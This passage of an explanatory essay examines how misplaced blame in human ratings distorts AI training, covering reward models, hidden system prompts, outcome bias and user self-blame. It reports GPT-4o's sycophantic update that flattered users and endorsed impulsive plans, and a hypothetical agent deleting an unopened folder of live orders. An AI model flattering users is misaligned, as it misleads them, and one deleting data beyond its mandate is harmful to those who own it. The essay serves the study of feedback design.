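When a reviewer refuses a deletion proposed by an agent, the refusal stops one mistake. The developer can also use it to train the model, so that agents built on the model propose fewer such deletions. But if the agent was only following the consultancy's system prompt, the reviewer has blamed the wrong party, and the training will change the model instead of the prompt that caused the mistake.

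### From a rating to a changed model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly start by asking people to choose the better of two answers to the same request. They then train a second AI system, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts people's choices. Finally, they train the original model to produce answers that score highly.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

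P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Conversely, if people prefer A in a share *p* of comparisons, the gap between the scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The formula does not include people's reasons for preferring A.

Ordinary users' ratings can also be used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report a test that removed only the thumbs data.

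OpenAI writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which is probably true, but the button doesn't record what went wrong or whose fault it was. Approval was also a poor guide. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

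OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so users' ratings can affect many other people. The sycophancy episode doesn't show that misplaced blame has distorted training, because nobody measured whom the users blamed.

### When raters can't see the instructions

Suppose that, after losing the wholesaler's orders, the consultancy adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent not to delete anything until the account holder confirms in writing. The laboratory later asks raters to compare two replies to a request for more space. The agent deletes temporary files immediately in the first reply and asks for the account holder's confirmation in the second. The raters can't see the system prompt, so they find the second reply unhelpful and reject it in 70% of comparisons.

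Under the Bradley–Terry model, this makes the reward for obeying the consultancy lower by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The raters blamed the agent for the consultancy's decision because they didn't know the consultancy had made one, not because they were careless.

How much the gap changes the agent depends on the training. In one common method, the developer penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

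new odds of obeying = old odds × e^(gap / β)

If these are the only two replies and the agent originally obeyed 90% of the time, a gap of −0.85 lowers that rate to 79% when β = 1. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, the same gap lowers it from 90% to 23%.

If raters who can see the system prompt prefer the obedient reply 80% of the time, the label depends on how many raters can see the prompt.

| Raters who see the system prompt | Comparisons the obedient reply wins | Reward gap in favour of obeying |
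|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 55% | +0.20 |
| All | 80% | +1.39 |

Real comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They would agree with themselves that often if they chose the answer they really preferred 80% of the time in each session (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Random errors like these shrink a reward gap without reversing it, and more ratings help average them out. But hiring more raters who couldn't see the system prompt would only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong answer.

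The reward model needs to see the system prompt as well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. It proves that training then combines the different contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how well it does on average against the others.

Suppose the raters see every system prompt, the reward model is given none, and one prompt in five contains the consultancy's restriction. Raters prefer the cautious reply 80% of the time when the restriction applies and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so it wins 24% of all comparisons. The reward model will score the cautious reply 1.15 points lower than the alternative whatever the system prompt, including for the consultancy that asked for caution.

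An experiment with AI judges shows that an evaluator can miss an agent's errors when it doesn't see the agent's logs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single errors in the logs of a simulated customer-service agent, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four of the six types of error left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these errors, depending on the type. It flagged the matching error-free runs just as often, so it had not detected the errors.

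When Mohammadi showed the same judge every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all of these errors and none of 100 error-free runs. It still missed most of the false promises Mohammadi had added to some replies, so the result needed checking as well as the steps. Human raters might do worse, since reading a long log is tedious.

### Repairing the set-up or the model

Developers who can see the system prompt and permissions can also decide what to repair.

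| What the log shows | Best repair | Risk of training on complaints alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a clear but bad instruction | Rewrite the system prompt | The model becomes less willing to follow configurers |
| The agent ignored a clear, reasonable instruction | Train the model | The reward model misses the point if it can't see the instruction |
| The agent made a bad choice that its permissions should have blocked | Narrow the permissions, and perhaps train the model too | The model errs less often, but can still do the same damage |

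The lost furniture orders belong in the last row. Training could make the agent less likely to delete an unopened folder, while narrower permissions would make the deletion impossible. If the cause is unclear, investigators can rerun the failed task with a different prompt.

A model can break a rule even when the configurer wrote it well. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models often overlook restrictions in system prompts or fail to resolve conflicts between the prompt and the user. Further training on realistic examples improved performance considerably. A consultancy that kept rewriting a clear instruction for such a model would leave the fault in the model uncorrected.

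Training can also spread a correction beyond the set-up that needed it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt, using a reward that happened to favour metaphors about these creatures. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions. OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses produced without that prompt.

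Goblins are mostly harmless, but a model could generalise more serious lessons in the same way. If the laboratory trained its model to ignore one consultancy's foolish restriction, the model might also become worse at following sensible restrictions elsewhere.

OpenAI has also done the opposite, using system prompts to compensate for faults in its models. It changed GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, then began restoring the older model on Monday. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblins, so it added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool. A prompt is quick to change, but the fault remains for anyone who uses the model without that instruction.

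### Results that arrive late

People can also blame the wrong component when a result arrives long after the decisions that produced it. Working out which earlier decision or component caused a result is called credit assignment, and computer scientists face the same problem when they train AI.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied misplaced blame with a naval battle game. Players had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Once a minute, they decided how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence, and another a number for attack. Players could see a running score, but they got the final result only after making all their decisions. Each person played six games.

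The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored best when they sent aircraft later and a few at a time. The attack adviser favoured attacking early. The timing of the attack had less effect on the score, but players tended to change that rather than their defence. After a bad game, many who had attacked early attacked later in the next one while defending much as before. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early.

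Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser, but the evidence is thin. They analysed the games of 26 of their 30 recruits and used players' moves to infer whom they blamed. They also asked players whether each adviser had given bad advice, but did not analyse the answers. A player who held back aircraft after a loss may have correctly decided that the defence had failed and then chosen a poor remedy. The games also varied in difficulty, which could have changed how people played.

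The players' decisions did not retrain either adviser. But if a developer had trained the advisers on these changes in play, the attack adviser would probably have received much of the correction the defence adviser needed.

### Judging decisions by their results

Raters may know which decision produced a result and still misjudge that decision because of luck. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time.

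Suppose the agent can either delete a folder unopened or ask Dana first. Deleting it earns 1 point 90% of the time, because it saves a few minutes, but loses 100 points the other 10%, for an average of −9.1 points. Asking is far better, because it always earns 0.5 points.

Raters who look only at results will still prefer the careless deletion in 90% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2 in favour of deleting folders without opening them. The loss of 100 points counts as only one lost comparison, because raters record which result was better but not by how much.

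Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people's preferences depend on the quality of decisions, which they measure as regret:

regret = Σ [V\*(*s*) − Q\*(*s*, *a*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation *s* if it acts as well as possible. Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the total it can expect if it takes action *a* first and then acts as well as possible. The sum runs over all the agent's actions. In the folder example, deleting the folder unopened has a regret of 0.5 − (−9.1) = 9.6, whether or not it contains live orders.

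To test this, Knox and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of short routes for a delivery van on a grid and collected 1,812 preferences. Regret predicted the preferences better than the money the van earned along each route. The regret formula typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the formula based on earnings and 50% for guessing.

Regret did better because it counted how much a route had improved or worsened the van's prospects, as well as the reward collected along the way. So people considered more than that reward. But nothing in that game happened by chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can ignore luck.

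Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closer to testing that. In one experiment, they added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit and varied the question they asked, with ten people in each group. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly move preferences towards low regret, but asking which path people would prefer "to start with" did, even though the researchers had designed that question to encourage a different way of judging.

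Training had a stronger effect in a game without chance. People who learned to calculate either regret or earnings gave preferences that matched the measure they had learned. But only the training on earnings clearly carried over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring.

These groups are too small to show how much the wording matters. A direct test of outcome bias would also have raters judge the same decision with either a lucky or an unlucky result. Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026 with people whose ratings train AI.

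*ClawTrack* (2026) describes an agent that spent eight turns on irrelevant searches, then found the answer by luck and got a perfect score. Across the paper's agent runs, process quality had a 0.47 correlation with success, so results are useful but incomplete evidence of good decisions.

Raters agree less about whether an AI agent followed the right process than about whether it succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.57 on whether an agent had achieved its goal and 0.45 on whether it had gone about it correctly. A developer may therefore have to choose between outcome labels, which partly measure luck, and process labels, which are noisier.

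### What people mean by praise and criticism

A rating can also make training go wrong if the person giving it means it as a message. In Ho, Cushman and colleagues' *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), 39 people trained cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. After each step, they could respond with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

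A dog that took the feedback as a message would learn which steps were right. But if people rewarded it for walking towards the house and punished it too little for going back, a dog that only wanted treats would walk back and forth for ever instead of going inside. Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that such a dog could exploit in this or a similar way. Ho and colleagues got much the same result with a scale of only physical rewards and punishments, and with one of only praise and scolding.

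People also interpret punishment as a message when they receive it. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected harmless punishments that conveyed a message to work as well as harmful ones.

If Dana gives the agent a thumbs-down after the orders are lost, she may mean that it should have asked first. A human technician would probably understand that. Training that uses only her rating lowers the score of the whole attempt, including the sensible decision to look for old files, so the developer needs many more ratings to separate the good steps from the bad one. A comment would help, as long as Dana knew what had gone wrong.

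*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with more negative attitudes to AI more often changed the labels it suggested, including labels that were already right. But they were more accurate overall, because they missed fewer of its errors. Being too ready to blame an AI can therefore do less damage to the feedback than being too slow to blame it.

### Users who blame themselves

When users wrongly blame themselves for an AI's failure, they give no feedback about it. Someone who thinks "I asked for that badly" has no reason to complain about the answer, even if the model should have understood the request or asked for clarification.

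Suppose an assistant is rude to 100 users, who all blame the assistant. It also misreads the requests of 1,000 users, of whom 900 blame their own wording and 100 blame the assistant. If a tenth of those who blame the assistant complain, and nobody else does, the developer receives ten complaints about each fault. The two faults will look equally common, although misreading affects ten times as many people.

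Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Knowledgeable people in Banks's interviews often blamed the user's prompting, so some of the users best able to describe a fault may also be the least likely to report it. But they were judging other users, and Banks did not study whether they complained about their own failures.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found explicit feedback in fewer than 4% of them. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, which concern common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness, but not self-blame. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback when the interface helped them to do so. Much of the missing feedback may therefore have nothing to do with blame.

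Satisfaction ratings can also miss failures. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación et al., 2026), 26 students reported on their use of ChatGPT over two weeks. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet they said 23.1% of their tasks failed. Long conversations failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges. The students chose which conversations to report, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower. They may have been satisfied with failed attempts because they blamed themselves or because the answers were still useful, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

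Developers can look for signs of a problem in users' follow-up messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' messages in the later turns contained feedback. The count includes implicit feedback, so it doesn't contradict the much lower figure for ChatGPT. A user who blames her own wording may still rephrase the request, which would alert the developer to a problem. But the developer can't easily tell whether she is correcting the model, correcting herself or asking for something new.

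Many dissatisfied users give few signs of it in their messages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for detecting dissatisfaction from users' messages. Users reported being dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases. The best method scored about 33% on a measure where random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%.

An experiment could fairly easily measure how often people don't report a failure because they blame themselves. Researchers could give people an assistant with a planted fault, record who presses the thumbs-down button, and only then ask whom they blame. Meanwhile, developers could ask users whether they got what they needed, as Ojewale and colleagues did, instead of asking only whether they liked the answer. Dana could answer no to that question without first deciding whether the failure was her fault.
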